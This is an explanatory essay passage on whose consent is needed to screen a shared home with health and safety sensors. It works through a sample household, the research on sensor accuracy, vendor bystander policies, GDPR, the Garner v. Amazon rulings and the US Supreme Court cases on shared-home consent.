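# Whose consent is needed to screen a shared home

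## What household screening is and who is affected by it

Household screening means deliberately searching a home's sensor data for signs of illness, danger or wrongdoing among the people there. The data may come from microphones and cameras, or from less obvious equipment such as a ceiling radar unit, a pad under a mattress or an ordinary Wi-Fi router. Software interprets the signals, and an assistant reports the result to somebody, for example in a phone alert that a person has fallen or a note that someone's breathing keeps stopping at night.

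Usually one person, the account holder, has registered the assistant and accepted its terms, but the sensors pick up everyone in range. That includes co-occupants (everyone else who lives in the home), guests, and domestic workers (people such as nannies, carers and cleaners who are paid to work in someone else's home). A bystander is anyone the system senses who neither chose nor configured it. The ethical question is whose agreement makes the screening permissible when some of these people have not agreed or have said no.

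The problem is familiar from health care. *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* (Martinez-Martin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) points out that sensors meant for patients also collect data on relatives, visitors and staff, which raises the question of whose consent is needed. Unlike a hospital research project, a home has no review board to put that question to.

### One home

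In an example household, Ana holds the account and wants screening, but her partner Ben objects. Ana's mother, who has early memory loss, lives with them, and so do a 15-year-old and a toddler. A nanny comes three days a week, a cleaner comes one morning, and a friend is staying this weekend. Of these eight people, only Ana has accepted any terms.

Ana has serious reasons for wanting screening. Her mother could fall while everyone else is out. Ben snores, and Ana suspects something worse. She would also like to know how the nanny treats the toddler when no one else is around. Ben does not want a machine, or Ana, to draw conclusions about his body from the way he sleeps, and nobody has asked the other six people.

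### What the sensors can detect

The stakes for these people depend on what the equipment can do, which varies considerably. Oliveira, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Unobtrusive Sensing at Home Towards Healthcare 5.0*, reviewed seven kinds of sensor across bedrooms, bathrooms, living areas and home offices. Such systems most often measure heart rate and breathing rate. A camera can derive both from slight changes in skin colour as blood flows, and a radar can do so from chest wall movement. Few of the systems have clinical validation.

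Sleep apnoea, in which the upper airway repeatedly collapses during sleep, is among the better-documented cases. Lechat, Proctor and colleagues (2026), in *Zero burden multi night monitoring with AI enabled technology*, recruited 100 people with suspected apnoea and gave them a Withings Sleep Analyzer, a retail pad that goes under the mattress. They compared its readings with one night of polysomnography, the standard sleep study, and had enough data to do so for 78 people. The pad flagged 39 of them as having moderate to severe apnoea, and the sleep study confirmed 29 of those cases. The pad missed 6 people whom the sleep study identified.

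Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Lechat and colleagues report a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 85%, though the counts in their paper work out closer to 83% and 77%. Some of the disagreement between the pad and the sleep study is probably due to the sleep study. The ten people whom the pad flagged but the sleep study didn't averaged under five hours' sleep on the night of the study, and their apnoea varied a lot from one night to the next.

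So a shop-bought device can indicate that someone probably has sleep apnoea, at least when doctors already suspect it. Screening a household is harder because most of the people in it will be healthy. If sensitivity and specificity were both 80% and one adult in ten had the condition, the device would flag 80 out of 1,000 adults correctly and 180 wrongly.

Radar can do the same job without touching the bed. *Radar-Based Detection of Obstructive Sleep Apnea* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2025) pooled 20 studies with 1,540 participants and found about 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity for moderate to severe apnoea. It also found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that disappointing results often go unpublished, so those figures are probably too high. Some consumer devices use this kind of hardware. *The Breakthrough of Sleep* (2026) describes the Sleepal AI Lamp, a bedside lamp with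 a 60 GHz radar that tracks sleep stages.

Fall detection has performed much better in the laboratory than in real life. *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* (2026) reports a radar system that detected 13 of 14 falls in test sessions with no false alarms, but adds that nobody has yet validated it with older adults in real homes. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) tested a system on unstaged falls in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*. They mounted depth cameras on the ceilings of residents' rooms at a Japanese care facility for Parkinson's disease and related disorders. The cameras reduce a person to a moving skeleton of 18 points. Over 6,272 hours, six residents had 74 falls within the cameras' view. The system detected 53% of them, rising to 68% after a software update, and more than half of its alerts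 were false.

The detector still did better than the staff, whose reports captured 28% of the falls. Ana could fairly say that even an unreliable detector would notice more than the family does. Newer systems may also do better, since the recordings date from 2022 and 2023. But the study was small, and it avoided the difficulty in Ana's home because every participant had given written consent and the researchers excluded anyone who had severe dementia or lacked the capacity to consent.

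Home sensors that detect falls are already on sale. Savona (2026), in *Aqara Introduces New Spatial Multi-Sensor*, reported the September release of the FP400, a home radar unit. According to a German preview, *Aqara FP400*, the manufacturer says the unit follows up to ten people at once, distinguishes standing, sitting and lying, and detects falls. That limit is high enough to include everyone in Ana's home, even the weekend guest.

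Screening for memory loss is less settled. Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025), in *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, reviewed 54 studies of whether speech can reveal early cognitive decline, and their pooled estimates were 80% sensitivity and 77% specificity. Most of those studies used set tasks, such as describing a picture or retelling a story. Ana's mother asking the kitchen speaker for the date is a different kind of sample, partly because people speak more slowly to machines. Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025), in *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks*, tested speech directed at a device by having 89 older people read commands to Amazon's Alexa. Other research does not use speech. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* (2026) concerns a cohort whose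 homes have motion detectors, door contacts, bed sensors and a sensor on the pill box, none of which can record video.

In July, Casana (2026) launched a $199 toilet seat that it says tracks blood-pressure trends, heart rate, blood oxygen and breathing. The company sells it as a wellness product, not for medical use. The seat recognises up to five registered people, and Casana says it calculates nothing for anyone else. If that is true, Ben can opt out by not registering, and the cleaner is excluded by default. The seat presumably still has to measure something about each person who sits on it to tell whether they are registered.

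Home routers can also be used for screening. Comcast (2026), the American internet provider, announced in August that its home Wi-Fi would double as a protection service at no extra cost. Its WiFi Motion feature detects movement from disturbances in the radio signals between the router and other connected devices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that customers have to opt in and that, according to the company, the feature does not identify anybody. SlashGear's *Millions Of Comcast Routers Are Now Wi-Fi Powered Motion Detectors* (2026) adds that the alerts go to the owner's phone and that Comcast keeps the data on its cloud for seven days, during which a court could order their release. The customer decides whether to opt in, and a nanny working in the home has no control over the setting.

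Whether Wi-Fi sensing stays anonymous depends more on the software than on the radio. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded 197 people walking near Wi-Fi equipment and trained a model to recognise them from signals that such equipment broadcasts in normal use. *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99.5% accuracy*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that the person need not carry a device. Todt told Physics World that once the model is trained, identification takes seconds. The study demonstrated an attack and is not evidence that Comcast identifies people this way. But it means that the claim "our sensor cannot tell who you are" can become false through a software change alone.

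Ana can easily get a camera to monitor the nanny with the toddler (Comcast includes an indoor one in a $15-a-month package). But none of these studies measured how well software can recognise the mistreatment of a child, so she has much less evidence here than she has for apnoea or falls.

### Findings, sought and incidental

Ben objects less to the sensing than to the findings it produces. A finding is an inference about a particular person, such as "this person probably has sleep apnoea". Movement in the hallway at three in the morning becomes a finding only when the system, or Ana, works out that it was the 15-year-old. Deciding which person a signal came from is called attribution, and it can go wrong, most obviously in a shared bed.

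A finding does not require a recording either. Engadget's *Apple is reportedly building a smart home camera that won't record video* (2026) describes an unannounced device that would store no footage but would recognise faces and send text descriptions of what happens in a room. The lack of footage would not help Ben much if the text included the information he objected to.

Some findings are incidental, meaning they turn up while the system is doing something else. Suppose Ana uses the mattress pad to track her own sleep. If she gets up early and Ben rolls over to her side, the pad logs his breathing. Similarly, the assistant's microphone might pick up a cry for help while it is taking down a shopping list. Other findings come from a search that someone set up. If Ana switches on apnoea detection for Ben's side of the bed, she has chosen whom to screen and for what condition, and probably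 which phone will get the alert.

A search of this kind raises the question of permission because Ana could ask Ben beforehand and Ben could answer. With the cry for help, there is no chance to ask first, so the only decision left is what to do with the knowledge, which is a separate problem with different answers.

The line between looking for a condition and finding one by accident is less clear than these examples suggest. Software seldom detects a condition unless it was designed to. A pad produces an apnoea score because engineers built it to and somebody left the feature on, so a result that surprises Ana may be exactly what the manufacturer intended the product to deliver. If she then leaves the pad in place to see more of Ben's pauses in breathing, she is looking for them deliberately.

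### What consent does

Consent makes permissible what would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon's incision is an assault unless the patient has agreed to it, and a visitor is a trespasser unless invited. The act is much the same either way, but a person who consents gives up their claim against it.

Ana can certainly give up her own claim against having her breathing measured. It is much less certain that she can give up Ben's, or that Ben has a claim at all against sensors in a home that is also hers. Screening someone without consent is also not necessarily wrong, because other things can make an act permissible. For example, people call an ambulance for an unconscious stranger without waiting for agreement. But screening is harder to justify when someone has refused, as Ben has, than when a friend didn't know there was anything to refuse.

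For agreement to have this effect, it usually has to meet four conditions, and Ana's home strains all of them.

The person needs to know what they are agreeing to. Truthfully telling the cleaner "there's a motion sensor in the hall" may still be inadequate because, as Martinez-Martin and colleagues noted, people may not realise what health predictions their data can support. The disclosure has to cover what can be inferred from the data as well as the device.

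The person also needs the capacity to understand and decide. The toddler has none, and the 15-year-old has a fair amount. Ana's mother may be able to decide about a fall sensor on a good day but struggle to decide about long-term analysis of her speech.

Consent also requires the freedom to refuse. Nothing physically prevents the nanny from saying no, but if she believes she would lose her job for it, her consent counts for less. Ben's freedom is limited too, because he would have to leave his own home to avoid the sensors.

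Finally, the person must be able to withdraw consent. Switching off a device stops new readings, but a company may keep old ones on its server for some time, and Ana will still know what she has read about Ben's sleep.

### Assistants built for one user

Most assistants were not designed with their effects on other people in mind. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how an assistant built around one user can affect others. It covers only assistants that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so it leaves out simpler equipment such as a mattress pad. Chen, Lu and colleagues selected 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026, from 4,086 database records and some further searching. They extracted 118 distinct risks from these studies, which gave their own evidence for 94 and conceptual arguments for the rest.

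The reviewers sorted the ways other people become involved into five pathways. People may share an assistant, deal with someone else's, or have separate accounts on shared infrastructure. Their details may be in another user's emails and files. They may also be near the sensors, which the reviewers call "sensing-mediated involvement". Household screening belongs to this last pathway because the nanny becomes involved by walking into the room.

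The risks fall into five groups, and three directly affect Ana's home. Assistants can attribute words or histories to the wrong person. They can pass information about one person to another, or infer sensitive things about people who never used them. They can also change how people treat each other. In families that shared an account, parents inspected what their children had typed, and adults on shared accounts censored themselves because others might look. The other two groups are failures to coordinate a group's plans and confusion over whose instructions count.

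Researchers had implemented or tested a remedy for only 32 of the 118 risks. They had proposed remedies for another 70 and had none for the remaining 16. The existing remedies for people near the sensors mostly limit what the system captures, for example by keeping only the owner's voice. One system crops camera images and asks for confirmation before uploading them, but from the user rather than from bystanders. Measures that would give bystanders a say, such as real-time consent or a way to opt out, are still proposals.

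Chen and colleagues caution that these numbers describe the literature, not how often harm occurs, and 30 of the 58 studies were preprints. The literature also has little on homes. Only six of the risks arose in households and families, compared with 31 in companies and other organisations. Evidence about what happens to people like the nanny or Ana's mother has to come from the law, research ethics and studies of monitored homes.

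Nor does a catalogue of risks determine whose agreement Ana needs. There are four main answers:

- The account holder decides, so Ana's agreement is enough for everyone her sensors pick up.
- Every adult in the home must agree, so Ben's refusal stops the screening.
- Each person decides only for themselves, so Ana may have findings about Ana, and the system must make none about Ben unless he agrees.
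- Purpose and safeguards matter more than consent, so screening for a serious need, with tight limits on what the system collects and who learns of it, can be permissible even though somebody has not agreed.

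## The view that the account holder's agreement is enough

On this view, Ana may switch on the screening because she lives there and runs the account. She might owe the other seven people the courtesy of telling them, but she does not need their permission. Households already make many decisions this way. One person picks the smoke alarm, changes the locks or puts a camera over the front door without asking the guests for permission.

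The best argument for the view is practical. Someone has to choose where the sensors go, keep them running, read the alerts and act on them. If everyone in range had to agree first, the friend staying for the weekend could refuse and leave Ana's mother without her fall detector, and the cleaner could do the same for one morning a week. Ana's mother could also fall while the others are still deciding. And with one person in charge, everybody else knows whom to complain to.

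Many people in families also leave decisions about gadgets to whichever partner enjoys them, because they would rather not hear about each new one. Someone who does that has agreed to something, even if they never saw the terms.

The argument from ownership is weaker. Ben lives there too, so any right that comes from living there is his as much as Ana's. Even a sole owner may not search a guest's handbag just because it is on her kitchen table. An inference about Ben's breathing is information about him rather than the home, and would still be about him if he moved out.

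A defender of the view can reply that Ana needs nobody's permission to lie awake and hear Ben stop breathing, or to tell him to see a doctor, so she should not need it to put a pad under the mattress. This is a decent reply, but it gets weaker the more a device detects beyond what a person in the room would notice. A fall sensor hardly goes beyond this, since anyone in the room would have seen the fall. A pad that detects apnoea adds a nightly log that Ana could not keep herself, and often a copy on a company's server. Software that listens for early cognitive decline would look for patterns in her mother's speech that Ana could not hear at all.

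### The European household exemption

European data protection law gives this view some support. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to an individual who handles personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Its preamble mentions private correspondence and address books as examples. While Ana stays within this exemption, the regulation gives her no duties, so she does not need Ben's consent or any other legal ground under it.

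The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted the exemption narrowly. Its two best-known rulings on this concern the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with nearly the same wording. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden put up web pages about other people in her parish and mentioned that one had injured a foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The Court held that the exemption covers private and family life, not publishing on the internet for anyone to read. It also treated the foot injury as health data.

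In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after vandals had attacked the house several times. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. The Court held that filming even part of a public space is not a purely household activity. But it noted that an owner's interest in protecting his family and property might still justify recording people without their consent.

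Ana's sensors point inwards, so *Ryneš* probably does not apply to her, at least if the sensors pick up nothing from the neighbours' side of the wall. *Lindqvist* would apply if she posted Ben's sleep chart on a public page. A camera on the nanny is a doubtful case, since Ana would be watching her partly as an employer.

The vendor gets no such exemption. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that supply the means for household data processing. If the pad sends data on Ben's breathing to the vendor's server and the server returns an apnoea score, the vendor is handling Ben's health data. It needs its own legal ground, and the obvious one is Ben's explicit consent, which Ana cannot give for him by ticking a box.

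The GDPR puts the main duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, and lighter ones on a "processor", which acts on the controller's instructions. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) points out that Ring and Google Nest describe the customer as the controller and themselves as processors. On paper, this leaves nobody with a controller's duties towards Ben, because the household exemption covers Ana and the company is only following her instructions. Lawmakers probably did not intend this. A company that uses recordings to improve its own products may also be a controller, whatever it calls itself, because it has chosen a purpose of its own.

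If a device did all its analysis inside the home and sent nothing out, the exemption might cover the whole arrangement. Ben would have no data protection claim against anyone, but he could still have a reasonable complaint against Ana. The exemption keeps regulators out of family life. It would presumably also cover someone who photographs pages of a partner's diary, and few people would conclude from that that partners are free to read each other's diaries.

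### What vendors tell the account holder

In practice, one person's acceptance is enough to start the device, and vendors then make that person responsible for everyone else. Liu and colleagues collected documents from about 100 smart home brands and chose 20 makers of doorbells and cameras to study by hand. They scored each maker's policy "yes", "partial" or "no" on six points. All 20 makers got a "yes" on the four points that mainly concern the customer, such as control over their own recordings.

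Makers scored much worse on the other two points, which concern bystanders. Eleven of the 20 clearly acknowledged that their products may collect data about people who are not customers, five did so partially and four not at all. (The paper describes the makers that mention this as a minority, but its own table shows 11 of 20.) None got a "yes" for giving bystanders a practical way to learn of the recording, object or seek redress. Eight got a "partial" and twelve a "no". An earlier study cited in the paper found that only 2 of 17 manufacturers mentioned bystanders, so mentions may have become more common, although the two studies may have counted differently.

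Ten of the makers use clauses the researchers classify as disclaimers. Most warn customers that they may have to put up a notice or obtain consent, depending on where they live. Two go further and have the customer vouch for other people. EZVIZ customers who submit someone else's information "warrant that you have obtained the approval of such individuals", and ADT customers declare that they have the authority to provide such information. If Ana accepted EZVIZ's terms and then entered Ben's details, she would be vouching that he had approved, knowing that he had not.

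The terms only weakly support this view. The products work as if the account holder's agreement were enough, but several vendors say in writing that it may not be. A vendor could fairly answer that only the customer knows who lives in or visits the house, but that doesn't explain why customers get so little help with informing those people and getting their consent. Liu and colleagues suggest notice stickers, recording lights and template consent forms, none of which would be expensive. Their sample covers only large brands with policies in English.

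*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in the policies and screens of 49 apps from the mainland Chinese App Store. Thirty-six of the apps can operate cameras. Nineteen of the policies describe sharing with other users, typically household members, but most do not explain how those people would agree to it. No app gave non-users notice, a way to consent, or a way to delete data about themselves. In one app, the account holder could change a household member's permissions without that person's agreement.

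One of these apps is close to Ana's case. Its family health feature collects heart rate and sleep patterns, and the account holder can submit a relative's data with the relative's consent. Most of the apps were vague about how anyone would obtain such consent.

Ring's face recognition similarly relies on the camera owner's agreement. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, the owner can label up to 50 familiar people and receive alerts such as "Mom at Front Door". The feature is off until the owner turns it on, and Ring tells customers to check whether local law requires consent. The set-up includes no step for getting the mother's consent. A proposed class action from June 2026, *Sigwalt v. Amazon*, challenges the feature on behalf of people who do not own the cameras. Amazon and Ring answer that the plaintiffs have not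 plausibly alleged that the company collected their biometric data, which a passer-by would find very hard to prove. As of September, the judge had not ruled on the companies' motion to dismiss, and written arguments were due to continue until 30 November.

### Four ways one person's click might bind another

Ana's acceptance binds Ben only if there is a legal or moral basis for binding him. *Garner v. Amazon*, a case in the federal court in Seattle, has tested four possible bases: agency, contract, estoppel and implied consent.

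The plaintiffs sued in 2021 over recordings that Amazon's Alexa speakers made when nobody was talking to them. In these "false wakes", a sound other than the wake word activates the speaker. A device makes about 2.4 million wake decisions a month and gets roughly one in a million wrong, so most people who live with a device will eventually be recorded by accident. Some plaintiffs were account holders, whom the court calls registrants. The others lived with a device that someone else had registered.

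Washington is an all-party state, so recording a private conversation requires the consent of everyone taking part. The same court's *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2022) describes the state's statute as among the most restrictive in the country. The account holders lost their wiretap claims at that stage because they had accepted Amazon's terms. Law Street Media's *Consumers Score Partial Victory Against Amazon in ‘Alexa’ Voice Recording Privacy Suit* reports that the other plaintiffs could continue because they had not accepted the terms.

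Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington considered the four routes in his *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (31 March 2026). A judge grants summary judgment only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, so the questions on which Amazon failed to get it remain open for trial.

Under agency law, one person can bind another if they have authority to act for them. An agent has authority if they reasonably believe, from what the other person has said and done, that the other person wants them to take a step with legal consequences for that person. Michael McNealy and his wife had bought the first Alexa device together. He had given her permission to use his name and to do anything she wanted on his behalf with electronic equipment, and she had set up particular functions he asked for. Lasnik held that her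 registration bound him.

Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up the device. Amazon relied on her remark that she was not technically minded and left such things to him. But she said this when describing who unboxed and assembled the device, and Lasnik did not think it had to mean anything more. Amazon had not shown that her husband was acting as her agent.

A federal court in California has read that state's law as automatically making spouses each other's agents, but Lasnik found no sign of such a presumption in Washington. The outcome for both couples depended on how far the partner without the account had taken part, not on their being married. Ben is in a stronger position than Tesoriero on that test because he has said no, and Ana cannot reasonably believe that he wants her to accept the terms for him.

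Amazon also tries to bind other people directly, by having whoever registers the device accept the terms on behalf of "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". Its fallback argument is estoppel, which prevents someone who knowingly takes the benefits of a contract from refusing its burdens. Both arguments failed because the plaintiffs were relying on wiretap statutes, which protect people who have signed nothing, rather than claiming anything under Amazon's terms.

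Lasnik repeated his earlier holding that using a tool, toy or appliance that someone else bought under a contract does not imply knowing about the contract. He distinguished a New York case in which a husband had shopped through his wife's Amazon account and so had implicitly presented himself as the account holder. Alexa requires no sign-in and does not check who is speaking, so the nanny who asks it for the weather is not implicitly claiming to be Ana.

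Amazon's last argument was that Tesoriero had given implied consent through her conduct. Amazon relied on *State v. Townsend*, a 2002 case in which Washington's Supreme Court held that a man who used email and a chat program had consented to the recording of his messages because he knew the software could record them. Lasnik accepted the comparison for commands, reasoning that anyone who deliberately speaks to a device that can work only by recording the command has consented to the recording.

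He rejected it for recordings triggered by false wakes before the lawsuit. When the device recorded Tesoriero talking to someone in her own home, she was not using any technology. She had no obligation to read Amazon's published policies, and their existence "somewhere on the internet" did not amount to notice. She knew that the speaker responded to its wake word, and she had created a voice profile so that it would recognize her speech better despite her accent, but this did not prove she knew it could record conversations that were not meant for it.

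The same order casts some doubt on how well informed the account holders were. They had accused Amazon of deceiving them about its data practices, and Lasnik assumed for the sake of argument that some of its statements about keeping and deleting recordings had been misleading. Their claim failed partly because they offered no evidence that they had ever read those statements. Most account holders probably don't read such statements. An average adult would need an estimated 52 to 71 minutes to read a typical policy in the Chinese sample studied by He and colleagues. This matters if the account holder is to agree for eight people, because she may not know what she has agreed to for herself.

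### Recording rules and the claims that survived

American federal law is more favourable to the account holder than Washington State's. The federal Wiretap Act allows a participant in a conversation to record it, and allows an outsider to record it if one participant has consented beforehand. Inside Class Actions, a legal blog, describes one party's consent as a complete defence.

If the kitchen speaker records Ana and Ben arguing, Ana's consent would probably be enough under the one-party rule, because she accepted the terms. But if it records Ben and the nanny while Ana is at work, her consent doesn't count, because she isn't part of the conversation. So even the one-party rule doesn't support the view that the account holder decides for everyone.

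The federal rule has an exception for people who intercept a conversation to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as an invasion of privacy). Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) explains that in *Nichols v. PeaceHealth*, a March 2026 case from the same federal district, the court required plausible allegations that the party had made the interception specifically to commit a separate wrong. Ben would have difficulty using this exception because Ana wants to protect her family.

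In *Garner*, Amazon counted as a party to the commands people gave Alexa, so the federal claims over those commands failed. Amazon was not a party to conversations the speaker picked up by mistake, but it argued that it had not recorded them intentionally and that the plaintiffs had no reasonable expectation of privacy around the device. Lasnik left both questions to trial, noting that Amazon had sold the speakers knowing that about 1% of recordings were false wakes. He did not discuss whether an account holder's own consent might cover his conversation with his wife.

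| Plaintiff | State | What decided the outcome | Wiretap claims after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garner and Johnson | California and Pennsylvania | Each had registered a device | None |
| McNealy | New Hampshire | His wife registered the device as his agent | None |
| Tesoriero | Washington | Amazon did not show agency, or consent before the lawsuit | State claim for false wakes before the lawsuit; federal claim for false wakes |
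| Babani | Florida | Amazon did not analyse Florida's statute separately | State claim; federal claim for false wakes |
| Watkins | Maryland | Amazon did not analyse Maryland's statute separately | State claim; federal claim for false wakes |

The Florida and Maryland claims survived mainly because Amazon assumed that the Washington arguments would apply to them too, so we can learn little from that outcome about how those states treat consent at home.

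These plaintiffs also have to sue as individuals, because in July 2025 Lasnik refused to let people without accounts bring a class action. They had offered no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). Top Class Actions' *Amazon Alexa class action alleging privacy violations moves forward* reports that he also thought consent and expectations of privacy would depend on what each person knew. That fits the idea that consent is personal, but few people will pay to sue over a handful of accidental recordings.

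The plaintiffs asked the court in April 2026 to reinstate the consumer protection claim, and Amazon opposed the request on 15 May. *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, Law360's running list of coverage, includes no later developments. The March order is one trial judge's decision, which other courts need not follow.

A later California ruling is less favorable to vendors. Otter's AI notetaker joins online meetings and transcribes them, and the company argued that it was an invited participant acting as the host's recording tool. A federal judge rejected that argument on 13 August 2026 at the motion-to-dismiss stage, where courts assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. According to National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*, the judge treated Otter as an eavesdropper under California law because it allegedly keeps the recordings and uses them to train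 its own models. The same reasoning could apply to a home assistant. If Ana invites the device in but the vendor uses what it picks up for its own business, her invitation may not make the vendor a party to Ben's conversations.

All these rules protect communications, which are only part of what a screening system senses. Washington's courts do not count non-verbal or unintelligible sounds as conversation, so the statute presumably does not cover Ben's snoring. Wiretap law probably does not protect Ben from a pad that measures his breathing, or Ana's mother from a radar that follows her across the room, because neither device records speech.

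### Whether staying in one's own home is agreement

Tesoriero's 2021 lawsuit showed that she knew about false wakes, but she went on living near the device and using it. The district court therefore held that under Washington law she had impliedly consented to recordings made after she sued, and she lost that part of her claim.

By this reasoning, Ben has not consented to the sensors in Ana's home until he hears about them, but he consents if he stays after Ana tells him. His objections do not change this, and they may even serve as evidence that he knew.

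This is defensible as a rule about secret recording. Wiretap laws exist largely to stop secret listening, and a person who knows about a speaker can mute it or talk somewhere else. Lasnik also relied on the fact that Tesoriero kept using the device, so the ruling does not establish that living near one is enough for consent.

This view is much less convincing as an account of what agreement is. Philosophers have argued for centuries about a similar claim, that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), set out conditions under which silence or inaction can count as consent. Among other things,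 the person must have a reasonably easy way to dissent and must not face extremely bad consequences for doing so.

Ben's situation does not meet those conditions if moving out is his only effective way to refuse. His staying shows only that he would rather live with the sensors than leave his partner and his home.

Ana might say that Ben has milder options, such as unplugging the pad or sleeping in another room. If she would accept his unplugging it as a refusal, his staying starts to look more like agreement, but then she is no longer deciding alone. If she would plug it back in, he has no real way to refuse. His options also depend on the type of sensor. He can avoid a mattress pad by sleeping on the sofa, but he can't do much about a router that senses movement throughout the flat.

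### From voice commands to health screening

Suppose Ana's mother asks the kitchen speaker for the date. On Lasnik's reasoning, she has consented to having that question recorded. Researchers have begun to look for signs of cognitive decline in how older people speak to Alexa, so it matters whether her consent also covers such analysis.

A footnote in the March order comes closest to an answer. The plaintiffs had tried to distinguish recording a command on the device from sending it to Amazon's servers. Lasnik replied that the issue was consent to the recording, not where Amazon made it or how it later stored or processed the audio. On a broad reading, once Ana's mother has spoken to the speaker, Washington's wiretap law would not stop anyone from searching the recording for signs of illness, but Lasnik was answering an argument about servers and had not been asked about health screening.

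The broad reading is hard to defend morally. Tesoriero made a voice profile so that Alexa would understand her accent. If a company used that profile to estimate her risk of dementia, it could hardly say that she had agreed, because the estimate has nothing to do with what she wanted and she had no reason to expect it. People who speak to a device accept what it has to do to answer them, and that doesn't include diagnosing them.

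Another Washington statute, the My Health My Data Act of 2023, is closer to this way of thinking. It treats health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, as health data. A company needs consent to collect such data for a specified purpose, unless the data is necessary for a product or service requested by the person the data is about. Ana requested the screening, while her mother requested only the date.

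## The view that every adult in the home must agree

If Ana cannot agree on behalf of the others, she could ask them instead. On this view, the adults who live in a home are equals in it, and none of them may screen the shared rooms while another refuses. The adults who live in Ana's home are Ana, Ben and Ana's mother. Ben has refused, so the kitchen, the hallway and the couple's bedroom stay unscreened until he changes his mind. The nanny, the cleaner and the weekend guest have no veto because they don't live there.

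Couples already treat some decisions as needing both partners' agreement. Either partner can buy a kettle alone, but most people would think it wrong to take in a lodger over the other's objection. Installing a device that senses everyone all day and sends the data to a company is more like taking in a lodger.

It is less obvious why the refusal should win. Ana and Ben are equals who disagree, and a veto gives Ben everything he wants and Ana nothing. If anything breaks the tie, it is that screening does something to Ben, whereas his refusal leaves Ana as she was before she bought the equipment. If Ben has a claim against others drawing conclusions about his health from his breathing, only he can give it up. Otherwise, their equality alone doesn't settle the disagreement.

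American judges have argued for decades about a similar deadlock, where one occupant of a home lets the police in and another objects or would have objected.

### When one occupant lets the police in

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search a home, unless someone with authority over it consents.

In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the consent of one person with common authority over a home is valid against an "absent, nonconsenting person" who shares that authority. Officers had arrested a bank robbery suspect in his front yard in Wisconsin. They didn't ask him whether they could search the house, but asked Gayle Graff, who came to the door and told them that she and the suspect shared a bedroom. They found $4,995 in a diaper bag in the bedroom closet.

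According to a footnote in the opinion, the authority to consent comes from people's joint use of the place, not from who owns it, which is why a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home. People who share a home have each "assumed the risk" that one of them might let someone search the common parts. By that reasoning, Ana's account gives her no authority that Ben and her mother lack.

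Unlike Matlock, who was sitting in a squad car when the police spoke to Graff, Scott Randolph was standing in front of the officers when they asked to search his home. In 2001 his estranged wife, Janet, called the police to their house in Georgia, told them that he used cocaine and said there was evidence of it inside. He refused a search outright. Janet agreed to one and took an officer to a bedroom, where he found a piece of drinking straw with a powdery residue.

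The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its brief in *Georgia v. Randolph* that either spouse's consent was enough. All four federal appeals courts that had considered the question agreed, as did most state courts. But the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the husband in 2006, by five votes to three.

Justice David Souter's majority opinion starts from the ordinary expectation that anyone who shares a home may let in a visitor while the others are out, even one they dislike. But a visitor at the door who heard one occupant say "come in" and another say "stay out" would not feel free to enter. Under property law, each co-owner may use the whole house, subject to the others' equal right, and if they can't get along, they can divide the property without a ruling on who was right. Souter concluded that no occupant has authority to override another, "whether the issue is the color of the curtains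 or invitations to outsiders". A disputed invitation therefore gives the police no more authority to enter than they would have without one, and they need a warrant.

Souter made an exception for households with a recognised hierarchy, such as parent and child, so the 15-year-old in Ana's home would have no veto. The exception doesn't let Ana overrule her mother, though, because adult children have no recognised rank over their parents.

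Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out in dissent that if neither occupant can overrule the other, the one who objects has no more authority than the one who invites. Justice Antonin Scalia made much the same point about spouses. When two equals disagree, their equality does not show that the one who refuses should win. The majority could side with the occupant who objected because the Fourth Amendment already forbids a search without a warrant unless something justifies it. Ana and Ben are tied in the same way, but Ben has no such constitutional rule against Ana, so he has to rely on a moral claim against being screened.

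### What people risk by sharing a home

Roberts's main argument was that people give up privacy by sharing. If two friends share a locker, each takes the chance that the other will open it for someone else. A roommate who saves pirated software on the drive of a shared computer has given up his privacy towards the other roommate. A person who wants to keep control can use a private room or "a locked suitcase under a bed". By this reasoning, Ben accepted some loss of privacy when he moved in with Ana, and he cannot complain when she makes use of it.

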